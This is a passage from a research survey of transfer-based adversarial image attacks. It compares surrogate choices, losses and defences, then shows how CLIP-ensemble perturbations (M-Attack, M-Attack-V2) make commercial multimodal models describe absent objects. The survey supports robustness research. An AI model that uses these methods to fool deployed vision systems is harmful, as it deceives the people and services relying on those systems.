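Training against changes of half a brightness level more than doubles the success rate, a far larger gain than DI gives the standard network. Further training erases most of that gain. At a budget of 8, the robust network is barely better than the standard one against Swin, though still much better against ViT.

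Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, had found the same peak for targeted attacks. They suggest that a slightly robust network relies on patterns that overlap with those of every ordinary network they tested, whereas two ordinary networks may share few patterns. A very robust network doesn't use many of the fragile patterns that ordinary targets depend on, so an attack on it doesn't change them.

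*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* attributes the same peak to a trade-off between a smoother loss and declining gradient similarity. It suggests that the decline may come from the training data. Adversarial examples differ from ordinary photographs, so a network trained on them learns from a different distribution than the target models did.

They tested this idea with other changes to the training data: blending two images, pasting part of one into another, blanking out a patch, and softening the labels. All four lowered gradient similarity, generally more at stronger settings, and made the networks worse surrogates. Some operations that help when applied to the image during an attack can therefore hurt when used in training the surrogate. Yun and colleagues found no such pattern, but they trained with flips and crops, which change a picture much less.

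Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, tested robust surrogates on more designs. They gave 36 architectures adversarial training, then attacked 16 large networks from four small surrogates, each in a standard and a robust version. Their attack combines momentum with gradients from 20 dimmed copies of the image. Standard targets classified 78% of the clean images correctly. Attacks from standard surrogates reduced this to 32.9%, and attacks from robust surrogates to 26.6%. (The gap was much wider on robust targets, at 48.1% and 13.2%.)

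All the robust networks in the study had a training budget of only 2/255, although the title suggests that defended models in general produce better attacks. Jiang and Chen's figures show that much of this advantage can disappear at higher budgets.

Awad and colleagues attribute the advantage to the image features the networks use. Maps of the most influential pixels show that a robust DenseNet relies on an ostrich's head, body and legs, while a standard one relies on feather texture and background. Perturbations aimed at the parts of an object should work on more networks than perturbations aimed at the textures one network relies on most. A few example maps can illustrate this explanation but can't prove it.

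### Why a particular wrong label is harder

Wang and colleagues ran untargeted and targeted versions of several transformation attacks, with a standard ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The last row is *Everywhere Attack* (2025), which was designed for targeted attacks and works on many regions of the image at once.

| Attack | VGG-16, untargeted (%) | VGG-16, targeted (%) | Seven unseen standard models, untargeted (%) | Seven unseen standard models, targeted (%) |
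|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block shuffle and rotation (BSR) | 96.8 | 27.2 | 84.5 | 27.0 |
| DeCoWA | 98.7 | 20.7 | 81.8 | 25.9 |
| OPS | 98.8 | 19.7 | 96.5 | 23.7 |
| L2T | 95.1 | 80.5 | 85.5 | 77.6 |
| Everywhere | – | 64.2 | – | 54.0 |

BSR makes VGG-16 misclassify almost every image but produces the chosen label only about a quarter of the time. OPS, the best untargeted attack, produces the chosen label even less often. Even on its own surrogate, it reached the chosen label on only 84.4% of images, which suggests that its random changes vary too much for the search to settle on one small region.

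L2T, which learns which combinations of transformations to use, loses far less than the others. This may be partly because it can adjust its choices 300 times in a targeted attack instead of ten. Although L2T was designed for untargeted attacks, it beats every method designed for targeted attacks in Wang and colleagues' tables. It is an exception to their conclusion that targeted methods generally do better than untargeted ones.

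An example with invented numbers shows why the targeted task is harder than the untargeted one. Suppose an unseen model gives a photograph of a dog the logits 10 for "dog", 8 for "wolf" and 1 for "car". The attacker wants "car", and the perturbation partly transfers, lowering "dog" by 3 and raising "car" by 5. The logits are now 7, 8 and 6, so the model classifies the image as "wolf". The attack succeeds as an untargeted attack but fails as a targeted one. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) similarly notes that an untargeted attack is in effect a targeted attack on whichever wrong label is easiest.

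Cross-entropy, the usual loss, makes matters worse. Its gradient with respect to the target label's logit is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the surrogate's probability for that label. At p = 0.99, the gradient is a hundredth of its largest possible value. This doesn't shorten MI-FGSM's steps, but rounding errors may swamp the gradient when p is extremely close to 1. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) also found that cross-entropy quickly raises the logits of other labels along with the target's, which leaves the target label with a small lead that is easily reversed on another model.

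A common remedy is to maximise the target label's logit directly, since the logit's gradient doesn't fade as p approaches 1. Springer and colleagues compared the two losses on ResNet-50 surrogates with different amounts of adversarial training, using 300 steps and ε = 16/255. Their adversarial training budget limits the overall length of the perturbation rather than the largest change to any pixel, so it isn't comparable with the budgets above.

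| Training budget | Loss | VGG-16 (%) | Inception-v3 (%) | ViT (%) | CLIP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | Cross-entropy | 9.6 | 10.6 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 0 (standard) | Logit | 40.0 | 43.6 | 3.9 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | Cross-entropy | 59.4 | 50.8 | 8.6 | 2.4 |
| 0.1 | Logit | 78.8 | 73.1 | 33.4 | 11.2 |
| 1 | Cross-entropy | 69.3 | 58.2 | 29.9 | 19.9 |
| 1 | Logit | 62.4 | 55.0 | 36.0 | 26.7 |

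With the standard surrogate, switching from cross-entropy to the logit loss quadruples success on VGG-16, and using a slightly robust surrogate almost doubles it again. With the most robust surrogate, cross-entropy does better than the logit loss on the two convolutional targets. This may be because that surrogate rarely assigns the target label a probability near 1, so the cross-entropy gradient doesn't fade.

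All of these attacks included DI and TI, which both weakened robust surrogates in Jiang and Chen's tests, so the robust rows may understate what such surrogates can do. However, Jiang and Chen did not test networks trained this way.

Targeted attacks also need many more steps. Gu and colleagues report that researchers had overestimated how hard targeted transfer is because they stopped their attacks after a few steps. Jiang and Chen's ten-step targeted attack on a standard ResNet-50 reached 1.2% success on Inception-v3 with DI, while Springer's 300-step attack with cross-entropy reached 10.6%. DI again lowered the robust surrogate's success on Inception-v3, from 5.2% to 3.6%.

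### Between convolutional networks and transformers

Awad's results can be sorted by the family of the surrogate and the target. The table gives the accuracy of standard targets after the attack, so a lower figure means better transfer.

| Surrogate and target | Standard surrogates (%) | Robust surrogates (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional to convolutional | 27.3 | 22.2 |
| Convolutional to transformer | 52.4 | 34.7 |
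| Transformer to convolutional | 41.1 | 34.3 |
| Transformer to transformer | 33.9 | 39.5 |

Robustness helps most when a convolutional network attacks a transformer, but it can hurt when the two networks are close relatives. Attacks from the standard DenseNet-121 cut DenseNet-201's accuracy to 8.5%, while attacks from the robust version cut it only to 12.0%. A pair of EfficientNets showed the same pattern. The study used only one transformer surrogate and one transformer target, which are also relatives, so the last row comes from a single pair.

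Attacks in the benchmark also transfer less well from a convolutional network to transformers than to other convolutional networks. BSR on ResNet-50 fools the three other convolutional networks on 94.4% of images and the four transformers on 77.1%. The gap is small when the surrogate is a transformer. The strongest attack on ViT averages 84.3% on the four convolutional networks and 85.8% on the three other transformers. This gap may be small because two of the convolutional targets, VGG-16 and MobileNet-v2, are easy to fool from almost any surrogate. Transformers also vary widely in how easily they are fooled. BSR fools Visformer on 89.3% of images but ViT on only 54.3%.

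Springer and colleagues concluded from their near-zero results on ViT and CLIP that standard convolutional networks and transformers learn largely different features. The benchmark suggests that this conclusion is too strong. ViT gives the chosen label to 41.5% of the images that L2T produces using a standard ResNet-50, and Swin to 84.3%, so the two families share many features that a better attack can exploit.

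Adding more convolutional surrogates is no substitute for such an attack. Untargeted attacks that simply average over four such models fool the benchmark's four transformers more than half the time, but targeted ones reach the chosen label only 0.6% of the time. L2T on ResNet-50 alone averages 73.7%. The targeted ensemble attack also reached the chosen label on only 40.4% of images for VGG-16, one of its own surrogates, so the search itself worked poorly, perhaps partly because of gradient conflict. MBA, which attacks many slightly different versions of a network, averaged 40.7% on the same transformers.

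## How well do defences hold up?

Some defences make the network less sensitive to small changes, while others try to remove the perturbation before the network classifies the image. Strong transfer attacks now defeat most defences that clean the image. Adversarially trained networks resist these attacks much better, but published success rates understate this resistance because they include images the network would misclassify even without an attack.

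### What each defence does to a perturbation

Adversarial training leaves the perturbation in the image and changes the network. At each training step, the defender searches for the perturbation δ that raises the loss most, then adjusts the network's parameters θ to lower the loss on the perturbed image. In effect, the defender tries to

minimise over θ the average of max J(x + δ, y), where ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

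The network learns to rely less on fragile patterns, so a perturbation that exploits those patterns in a surrogate changes the network's output less. But the network also becomes less accurate on clean images.

Ensemble adversarial training also uses perturbations made for other, fixed networks. A network trained only on its own one-step perturbations can learn a misleading gradient at the clean image, which makes those perturbations harmless but leaves the network vulnerable to others. Perturbations from other networks don't depend on its gradient, so this method trains the network directly against transfer attacks. The three adversarially trained Inception networks in the earlier tests of combined attacks were trained with this method.

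HGD, the denoising network that won the 2017 defence competition, estimates the perturbation and subtracts it. Its designers trained it to restore the classifier's internal activations instead of the exact pixels, because a small leftover perturbation can grow as it passes through the layers. NRP also cleans the image with a network, but one trained without labels.

Randomly resizing and padding an image shifts and rescales the perturbation, so its fine pattern no longer lines up with the pixel grid the attacker computed it for. The attacker can't predict the random draw but can optimise over many draws, and the DI attack adapts this defence to do so.

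Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the image and returns the most common label. It comes with a mathematical guarantee. If the noise has standard deviation σ and one label wins with probability p, no perturbation shorter than

σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the answer. Length here is the square root of the sum of squared changes, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, for example, the limit is 1.16. A perturbation that changes every value of a 224 by 224 image by 16/255 has a length of 24.3, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

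DiffPure adds noise to the image, then removes it step by step with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic pictures. The noise masks the perturbation, and the model fills in plausible detail. The noise must be strong enough to do this without destroying the object, so a fine-grained perturbation should be easier to remove than a broad, smooth one.

### Eight defences in 2019

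Dong and colleagues tested TI, their gradient-blurring method, on eight defences: three networks with ensemble adversarial training, HGD, random resizing, JPEG compression, a method that smooths out fine variation, and the third-placed defence from the 2017 competition. The attack averaged the logits of four normally trained networks and used ε = 16.

| Attack on four surrogates | Ensemble adversarial training (%) | HGD (%) | Random resizing (%) | JPEG (%) | All eight (%) |
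|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 21.5 | 4.9 | 13.8 | 38.1 | 21.4 |
| MI-FGSM | 43.9 | 38.6 | 32.8 | 67.7 | 45.6 |
| DI | 58.4 | 57.7 | 51.7 | 82.5 | 61.9 |
| MI-FGSM with TI | 73.5 | 73.3 | 68.3 | 77.2 | 72.8 |
| DI with TI | 81.8 | 82.6 | 81.4 | 83.4 | 82.0 |

Blurring the gradient (TI) raised the average success of MI-FGSM by 27 percentage points. JPEG compression was already weak against DI, so adding TI raised success against it by less than a point. Using an ensemble also helped, since DI with TI averaged only 41.1% when Inception-v3 was the sole surrogate. None of the surrogates had any defence, and the attack used no knowledge of how the defences worked. Dong and colleagues concluded that these defences were "far from real security".

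### Five defences in the 2026 benchmark

The table shows how well the five defences in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues perform. All attacks use a ResNet-50 as the surrogate, except plain averaging and MBA, which use four convolutional networks.

| Attack | Adversarial training (%) | HGD (%) | Smoothing (%) | NRP (%) | DiffPure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 39.7 | 5.9 | 26.2 | 42.3 | 8.7 |
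| MI-FGSM | 40.6 | 17.9 | 27.4 | 58.5 | 13.3 |
| DI | 41.4 | 42.0 | 28.8 | 58.3 | 19.9 |
| TI | 41.7 | 25.4 | 32.5 | 56.6 | 32.3 |
| Plain averaging | 43.4 | 63.0 | 31.4 | 93.8 | 20.6 |
| MBA | 48.6 | 90.8 | 36.7 | 82.3 | 24.8 |
| BSR | 44.8 | 84.7 | 33.2 | 76.3 | 32.4 |
| DeCoWA | 50.5 | 90.1 | 43.1 | 77.5 | 41.3 |
| OPS | 60.9 | 98.1 | 69.4 | 92.5 | 88.9 |
| DRA | 70.8 | 93.2 | 85.7 | 86.4 | 75.3 |

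HGD works against weak attacks but fails almost completely against strong ones. NRP performs poorly even against I-FGSM, which fools it more often than it fools any of the seven unseen networks without a defence.

DiffPure is much harder to fool, but the results fit its expected weakness to smooth perturbations. TI does slightly worse than plain MI-FGSM against unseen standard networks but succeeds more than twice as often against DiffPure. BSR fools the standard networks far more often than TI does, but the two are equally successful against DiffPure.

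Extra surrogates help attacks much more against HGD than against adversarial training. Going from one surrogate to four raises MI-FGSM's success rate by 45 points on HGD but by less than three on the adversarially trained network.

The distribution relevant attack (DRA) is the strongest in the table against adversarial training and smoothing. It first fine-tunes the surrogate so that its gradients reflect how real images of each class are distributed. This may make the surrogate resemble defended networks, whose gradients follow visible shapes.

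The scaling study by Liu and colleagues also tested defended targets, using targeted attacks with half the benchmark's perturbation budget. Enlarging the ensemble of normally trained surrogates raised success by more than 70 points on HGD, 30 on DiffPure and 20 on adversarially trained networks. (The paper's introduction mentions only a gain of "over 10%" on defended models.)

Liu and colleagues conclude that more surrogates can break adversarial training, but they tested only two early forms of it, one-step FGSM training and ensemble adversarial training. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found that one-step training that always starts from the clean image doesn't protect a CIFAR-10 network from multi-step white-box attacks. Starting from a random point near the image largely fixes this. Liu and colleagues' result therefore doesn't show that large ensembles defeat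 better-trained networks.

### How many of the errors come from the attack?

The benchmark's success rates include errors on clean images, which probably account for most of I-FGSM's 39.7% on the adversarially trained network. Wong and colleagues trained two ImageNet versions of that network, and Wang and colleagues don't specify which they used. The version trained with a budget of 2/255 misclassifies 39.1% of clean images, and the 4/255 version misclassifies 44.6%. The first figure is almost the same as I-FGSM's score. The second is higher, so it would fit only if the benchmark's 1,000 images are easier than average.

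The benchmark's lowest score on this network is 38.4%, for an attack called ADA. The clean error is probably not much higher than that, because perturbations should rarely turn wrong answers into right ones.

If c is the clean error and s the published success rate, the share of correctly classified images that the attack flips is approximately

q = (s − c) / (1 − c)

The table uses c = 38.4%.

| Attack | Published success (%) | Correctly classified images flipped (%) |
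|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 39.7 | 2 |
| MI-FGSM | 40.6 | 4 |
| DI | 41.4 | 5 |
| BSR | 44.8 | 10 |
| DeCoWA | 50.5 | 20 |
| OPS | 60.9 | 37 |
| DRA | 70.8 | 53 |

A somewhat lower clean error would change these estimates only slightly. With a clean error of 36%, I-FGSM would flip 6% of the correctly classified images and OPS would flip 39%. Most attacks therefore have little effect on this network, but the strongest ones cause many misclassifications.

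Targeted attacks support this reading because an ordinary mistake rarely matches the attacker's chosen label. Almost all targeted attacks score between 0% and 0.3% on the adversarially trained network. OPS is the exception at 45.2%, which is suspicious because it reaches the chosen label on at most 34.3% of images for any unseen standard network. The OPS results for the defences may count any wrong label as a success, in which case the 45.2% would again consist mostly of errors the network makes on clean images.

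Clean errors probably also explain most of the 26% that I-FGSM scores on randomised smoothing. They matter little for HGD, where ADA scores only 1.4%. Judging by the lowest score on each defence, they could account for up to about 18 points of an attack's average over all five defences, such as MI-FGSM's 31.5%.

In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) reduce this problem by counting how often the attack changes the network's prediction. They attacked an adversarially trained ResNet-50 using a standard WideResNet-50 as the surrogate, with ε = 4/255 and 5,000 images. MI-FGSM changed 1.7% of the predictions, DI 2.2%, Admix 2.7% and TI 2.8%.

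In another test, apparently with ε = 16/255, MI-FGSM changed 10.5% of the robust network's predictions, compared with 88.8% for an undefended ResNet-50. Running five times as many steps raised the robust network's rate only to 12.7%. These rates are higher than the estimates for the benchmark, possibly because they include changes from one wrong label to another.

Rounding can also affect results. Several studies test adversarial images that have fractional brightness values, which an ordinary image file can't store. Wang and colleagues recommend saving each image as a PNG or JPEG before testing it, as a real attacker would have to.

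### Defences that use transformations or ensembles

Defenders can also combine many networks and transformations. One such defence has 72 sub-models, each trained on images transformed in a different way. It transforms the input for each sub-model and combines their answers, for example by majority vote. Defenders hope that a perturbation will fool only a minority of the sub-models.

*Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) presents two adaptive attacks, which are tailored to this defence. Both target sub-models whose transformations are reversible, such as shifts, flips and quarter turns. The attacker can compute a perturbation on the transformed image, then undo the transformation.

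The first attack uses 100 images to find the sub-model whose perturbations transfer best, then attacks only that one. With a standard multi-step method, perturbations transferred between sub-models 59.7% of the time on average. Attacking one sub-model cut the whole ensemble's accuracy to 32.6% on average.

The second attack repeatedly picks sub-models that still classify the image correctly and adds a perturbation for each, until it fools them or uses up the budget. This made methods that search for very small perturbations effective too. One of them, DeepFool, did little harm in the single-model attack but reduced the ensemble's accuracy to about 20% in this one.

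Irreversible transformations, such as compression and filtering, protected the ensemble somewhat better, with accuracy of around 50%. Adding more sub-models made little difference, and Liao and colleagues conclude that the protection comes mainly from the irreversible transformations.

Combining a robust network with a standard one can create a weakness to transfer attacks. Djilani and colleagues tested such a pair, and it ranked second among their nine defended models against AutoAttack, a standard set of strong, mostly white-box attacks. But it did worse than much smaller networks with ordinary adversarial training against MI-FGSM, DI and several other transfer attacks. The researchers suggest that perturbations made on standard surrogates fool the standard half of the pair.

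Ali, Azad and colleagues (2025) returned to random cropping, resizing and rotation at test time in *Random transformations to improve mitigation of query-based black-box attacks*. They tested these transformations against the Square attack, which changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that lower the true label's score. Because each query gets a new transformation, the attacker can't easily tell whether the patch or the transformation changed the score.

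The attacker in the main test could make 100,000 queries and averaged ten answers for each decision. On ImageNet, cropping and resizing kept accuracy 9.4 points higher than a leading defence that adds random noise, and rotation kept it 7.5 points higher. These results don't show that these transformations would stop transfer attacks, which don't need to compare scores. DI and BSR already optimise the perturbation over similar transformations, and random resizing failed on 81.4% of images in the 2019 tests.

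Ali and colleagues note that adaptive attacks defeated most earlier defences that process the input. Djilani and colleagues describe a study in which fixed preprocessing made attacks seven times less effective if the attacker didn't know about it, but attacks designed around the preprocessing easily overcame it.

None of the studies discussed here tests a defence from 2025 or 2026 against an attack that combines several surrogates with strong image transformations. The benchmark covers five defences from 2018 to 2022 and tests ensembles and transformations separately.

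### Why surviving a transfer attack proves little

A network's robust accuracy is the share of images that it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Testing all possible perturbations is infeasible, so researchers run particular attacks. Each attack gives only an upper limit:

robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under the attack

A weak attack gives only a high upper limit on a network's robustness. Djilani and colleagues found that, at the same budget of 4/255, transfer attacks from one surrogate changed 1% to 3% of an adversarially trained ResNet-50's predictions, while the query-based Square attack changed 16.1% and AutoAttack changed 43.8%. A tester who used only the transfer attacks would greatly overestimate the network's robustness.

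The network in the 2026 benchmark has the same problem. Wong and colleagues attacked each version at the budget it was trained on, using 50 white-box steps from ten random starting points. Accuracy fell from 60.9% to 43.4% at 2/255 and from 55.5% to 30.2% at 4/255, so the networks lost 29% and 46% of their correct answers. By the estimate above, BSR flips only about 10% of correct answers with a budget at least four times as large.

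How well a defence holds up also depends on the surrogate. In Djilani and colleagues' tests, switching Ghost Networks from a standard to a robust surrogate raised the attack's success rate on a strongly defended Swin transformer from 0.5% to 8.2%. A defence that resists one attack can also fail against a better one. HGD misclassified only 4.9% of images under the one-step ensemble attack in 2019, but 98.1% under OPS in 2026 with the same perturbation budget.

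Transfer attacks are still useful for testing defences because a successful one proves the network is vulnerable. They can also reveal obfuscated gradients, which occur when a defence makes the network's gradients useless to an attacker without making its predictions more stable. White-box attacks that rely on those gradients then fail, but a perturbation computed on another network may still work. If a transfer attack beats a white-box attack with the same budget, the white-box attack must have missed perturbations that work.

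A model's performance against strong white-box attacks is a better guide to its performance against transfer attacks than the other way round. Among the models that Djilani and colleagues tested, those that resisted AutoAttack better also tended to resist black-box attacks better. The relationship levelled off among the most robust models, and the mixed pair was an exception.

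## Are systems with hidden workings fooled?

Perturbations computed on public networks fool commercial systems whose design and training data are secret. They have made an image-labelling service return wrong labels and recent multimodal language models describe objects that aren't in the picture. Reported success rates vary widely, partly because researchers define success differently. If the attacker can also query the target, a well-matched surrogate can greatly reduce the queries needed.

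### An image-labelling service in 2016

Liu and colleagues ended their 2016 study of five ImageNet networks with a test on Clarifai, a company that sells image classification. They didn't know Clarifai's model or training data, and its labels differed from ImageNet's. They submitted 100 original photographs, which Clarifai labelled correctly, and 400 adversarial images. Clarifai mislabelled most of the 200 untargeted images. For the 200 targeted images, they compared those made on VGG-16 alone with those made on four networks.

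| Surrogates | Labels unrelated to the true object (%) | Labels close to the chosen one (%) |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 57 | 2 |
| Four networks | 76 | 18 |

In one case, the researchers perturbed a photograph of rose hips towards "stupa", a Buddhist monument, and Clarifai returned "Buddha", "gold" and "temple". The ensemble's 18% is about half the 38% it achieved on ResNet-152, the ImageNet network left out of the ensemble.

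The researchers judged by eye whether a label was close to the target. The ensemble images were also more distorted, with a root mean square change of about 31 brightness levels compared with 24. The extra distortion may explain some of the increase in unrelated labels. It is less likely to explain the labels close to the target, because larger perturbations from a single surrogate had not improved targeted transfer between the ImageNet networks.

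### From class labels to image embeddings

A multimodal language model answers questions about pictures in free text, without a fixed list of labels, so an attacker can't simply raise the probability of a class. The attacker can instead target the part of the system that processes the image. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* that most of these systems have an image encoder, which turns the picture into lists of numbers called embeddings. Another component converts the embeddings into input for the language model.

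Many systems use a CLIP encoder, which gives a picture and its caption similar embeddings. CLIP encoders are natural surrogates because many of them are public. Sometimes the surrogate is the same encoder that the target uses. According to *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), the open models LLaVA and OpenFlamingo both use the paper's surrogate CLIP encoder, while Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Kimi-VL use other encoders. With a closed model, the attacker has to hope that the hidden encoder has learned features similar to the surrogate's.

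The attacker picks a target picture, such as a photograph of a cat, and tries to give the perturbed image a similar embedding. With N surrogate encoders f₁ to f_N, the problem is:

maximise (1/N) Σ cos(fᵢ(x′), fᵢ(x_target)) subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

Suppose an encoder with two output numbers gives the original picture the embedding (0.8, 0.6) and the target picture (0.6, −0.8). Their cosine is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. If the perturbation moves the original's embedding to (0.96, −0.28), the cosine rises to 0.8. The perturbed image still looks like the original to a person, but its embedding is now much closer to the target's. The rest of the attack stays the same, including the gradient steps, the perturbation budget, the ensemble and the image transformations.

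### Twelve CLIP surrogates

The 2024 study that found the logarithmic scaling law also tested multimodal models. Liu and colleagues first attacked three open models, using ImageNet classifiers as surrogates. Success again rose with the number of surrogates, but the multimodal models were harder to fool than ordinary classifiers. The researchers then switched to 12 CLIP-type encoders as surrogates and added six commercial targets. The table shows how often the attacker's chosen object appeared in three of the commercial models' descriptions of the perturbed picture.

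| Chosen object | GPT-4o, ε = 8/255 (%) | GPT-4o, 16/255 (%) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 8/255 (%) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 16/255 (%) | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 8/255 (%) | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 16/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 58 | 99 | 56 | 91 | 40 | 92 |
| Car | 22 | 52 | 18 | 42 | 16 | 50 |
| Ship | 57 | 91 | 41 | 79 | 35 | 82 |
| Deer | 40 | 89 | 37 | 74 | 29 | 82 |
| Bird | 56 | 97 | 38 | 80 | 38 | 83 |

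The paper's headline figure of over 90% on GPT-4o holds for three of the five objects, and the average across all five is 86%. Halving the perturbation budget roughly halves the success rate.

A language model judged whether each attack had succeeded by reading the target's description and answering yes or no to whether the description mentioned the object. This test is loose, because a description that mentions a faint cat-like pattern on a photograph of a bus could pass even though the target recognised the bus. The table also doesn't show how often unperturbed pictures would pass, and some of them might already contain a car or a bird.

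Liu and colleagues also used a stricter test, which required the description to say the object was there without mentioning noise, poor quality or editing. At ε = 8/255, success under this test was about ten percentage points lower, but still above 30% for most objects.

The low figures for "car" may also be partly due to how success was measured. When the researchers used ImageNet surrogates against three ordinary classifiers, attacks targeting "car" succeeded about as often as those targeting "ship" (58–79% and 62–77%). Free descriptions can use other words, such as "vehicle" or "truck", which a judge might not accept. The choice of target picture could matter too, and the study doesn't separate these causes.

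### Random crops and CLIP ensembles

*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examines why earlier attacks on commercial models failed. The failed perturbations resembled noise spread evenly across the picture and lacked clear details of the target object. Some of the models' descriptions of the images were vague, using words such as "blurry" or "abstract".

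At each step, M-Attack takes a random crop of the adversarial image, enlarges it to full size and moves its embedding towards that of the target picture or a crop of the target. Each crop covers at least half of the image, so successive crops overlap. M-Attack averages the similarity over three CLIP encoders, so it combines a random transformation with an ensemble, as the attacks on classifiers do.

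On 100 images with ε = 16/255, M-Attack succeeded 95% of the time against GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 and 78% of the time against Gemini 2.0 Flash. Its success rate was only 29% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 37% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The ensemble and the cropping both contribute to the method's success. Removing the ensemble lowered success by about 40%, and most attacks failed without cropping of the adversarial image. The version without any cropping brought the embeddings closest together on the surrogates but transferred worst, the same overfitting that occurs with classifiers. Rotating or shifting the image worked fairly well in place of cropping, but random colour changes, which had helped considerably against ImageNet classifiers, did not.

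Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced a successor, M-Attack-V2, in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*. They found that successive gradients in M-Attack are almost orthogonal, even when the crops overlap heavily. They attribute this partly to the fixed grid of patches in vision transformers, because a small shift changes the contents of every patch and therefore the gradient. The gradient of a ResNet-50 was much more stable.

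M-Attack-V2 therefore averages the gradients of ten crops at each step. Averaging cancels only the variation that the crops don't share, as it does with surrogates. The method also uses momentum, a fourth CLIP encoder and two more target pictures similar to the first.

### Results on 2026 models

Zhao and colleagues tested the attacks on newer commercial models, again with ε = 16/255 and 100 pairs of pictures.

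| Attack | GPT-6 Astra (%) | GPT-6.1 Sol (%) | Claude Sonnet 5.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSA-CWA (CWA with random frequency changes) | 11 | 12 | 17 |
| M-Attack | 40 | 40 | 85 |
| FOA-Attack (also matches local features) | 44 | 45 | 87 |
| M-Attack-V2 | 60 | 61 | 97 |
| M-Attack-V2 with two more surrogates | 73 | 75 | 99 |

The two additional surrogates are not CLIP encoders, so the last row again suggests that adding new kinds of model to an ensemble helps. The perturbation budget still matters. At 8/255, M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 44% to 51% of images with the GPT-6 models, and at 4/255 no attack exceeded 20%.

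Newer models are not consistently harder to fool. M-Attack's success rate fell from 95% on GPT-4o to 40% on the GPT-6 models, but rose from 29% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 85% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. The two studies used different language models as judges, which may explain some of the change, but probably not shifts this large in opposite directions.

A low success rate may also reflect a poor choice of surrogates rather than a robust target model. Surrogate pairs with small patches had success rates of 91% to 96% on GPT-4o but only 5% to 16% on Claude 3.7. A pair with larger patches reached 79% on GPT-4o and 70% on Claude 3.7. An ensemble with mixed patch sizes reached 99% on GPT-4o and 67% on Claude 3.7.

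Models that reason at length before answering are not clearly safer. M-Attack reached 94% on o1, and M-Attack-V2 reached 98% on o3. Sometimes o3 noticed odd marks in the picture but still described the target object. Zhao and colleagues point out that reasoning in text doesn't change the visual features the encoder supplies.

In 2026, Jia and colleagues, who developed FOA-Attack, added random changes of brightness and white balance, and report that the new version consistently outperforms earlier attacks. This suggests that some colour changes can help here after all. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows that the effect occurs in ordinary browser interfaces as well as programming interfaces. In the browser, GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all described a perturbed picture of a panda as a dog, and one of a pizza in terms of elephants. These are selected examples,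 so they show that such errors are possible but not how common they are.

### Why the percentages aren't comparable

In the M-Attack studies, the target model describes both the adversarial image and the target picture, and a second language model scores how similar the two descriptions are. A score above 0.3 counts as success. Li and colleagues also labelled each target picture by hand with several keywords, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake", and checked how many appeared in the description of the adversarial image. M-Attack's success rate on GPT-4o is 95% by the similarity score, 54% if at least half of the keywords must match, and 13% if all must match. For M-Attack-V2 on GPT-6 Astra, the rates are 60%, 50% and 20%. The attacks therefore often convey the general subject of the target picture but seldom all its details.

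Later papers set higher thresholds. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) requires a similarity above 0.5. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) includes a test at 0.8, in which AnyAttack, an older method, succeeded on GPT-4o 0.1% of the time. Li and colleagues had measured a 42% success rate for AnyAttack on GPT-4o at a threshold of 0.3.

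The threshold can't explain all of that difference. AnyAttack's average similarity in the later test was 0.044, so at most 15% of the images could have scored above 0.3. The images, the judge or how the researchers ran the attack must also have differed.

The same applies to SSA-CWA, which both studies tested on GPT-4o at 16/255. It averaged 86% in the scaling study but reached only 9% in Li and colleagues' tests. The scaling study used 12 encoders and required only a mention of a common object, while Li and colleagues used a smaller ensemble and compared whole descriptions. Neither study shows how much each difference contributed to the gap.

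Results also vary within one paper. Zhao and colleagues report 60%, 68% and 69% for what appears to be the same attack on GPT-6 Astra. With only 100 images, small differences between attacks mean little.

### When the attacker can query the target

A pure transfer attack gets no feedback, so the attacker can't correct a perturbation that fails. If the target accepts queries, the attacker can take a direction from the surrogates and use the target's answers to adjust it. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-Label Attacks with Transfer-Based Priors*, did this for targets that return only a label. They tested it on public ImageNet networks, not commercial products.

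Let g(θ) be the distance from the clean image, in direction θ, to the nearest image that the target misclassifies. The attacker looks for the direction with the smallest g. Measuring g takes several queries because the attacker must narrow down the distance at which the label changes. An older method, Sign-OPT, saves queries by trying many random changes to the direction and checking only whether each one reduces g, which takes one query per change.

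Random changes give a poor estimate of the gradient in a space this large. For a 224 by 224 image, the estimate from 200 random changes has a cosine of about 0.03 with the true gradient of g. Adding one surrogate gradient with a cosine of 0.04, the highest average between networks in the 2016 study, would raise this to about 0.05.

The new method, Prior-OPT, first combines the random changes into a single direction u. It then measures g a small step h along u and along each surrogate's gradient pᵢ, after making these directions orthogonal. The estimated gradient is

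v = Σ [(g(θ + hpᵢ) − g(θ)) / h] · pᵢ + [(g(θ + hu) − g(θ)) / h] · u

The target's answers determine how much weight each surrogate gets. A surrogate gets little weight if moving along its gradient hardly changes the distance. The attacker then moves θ against v and repeats the process.

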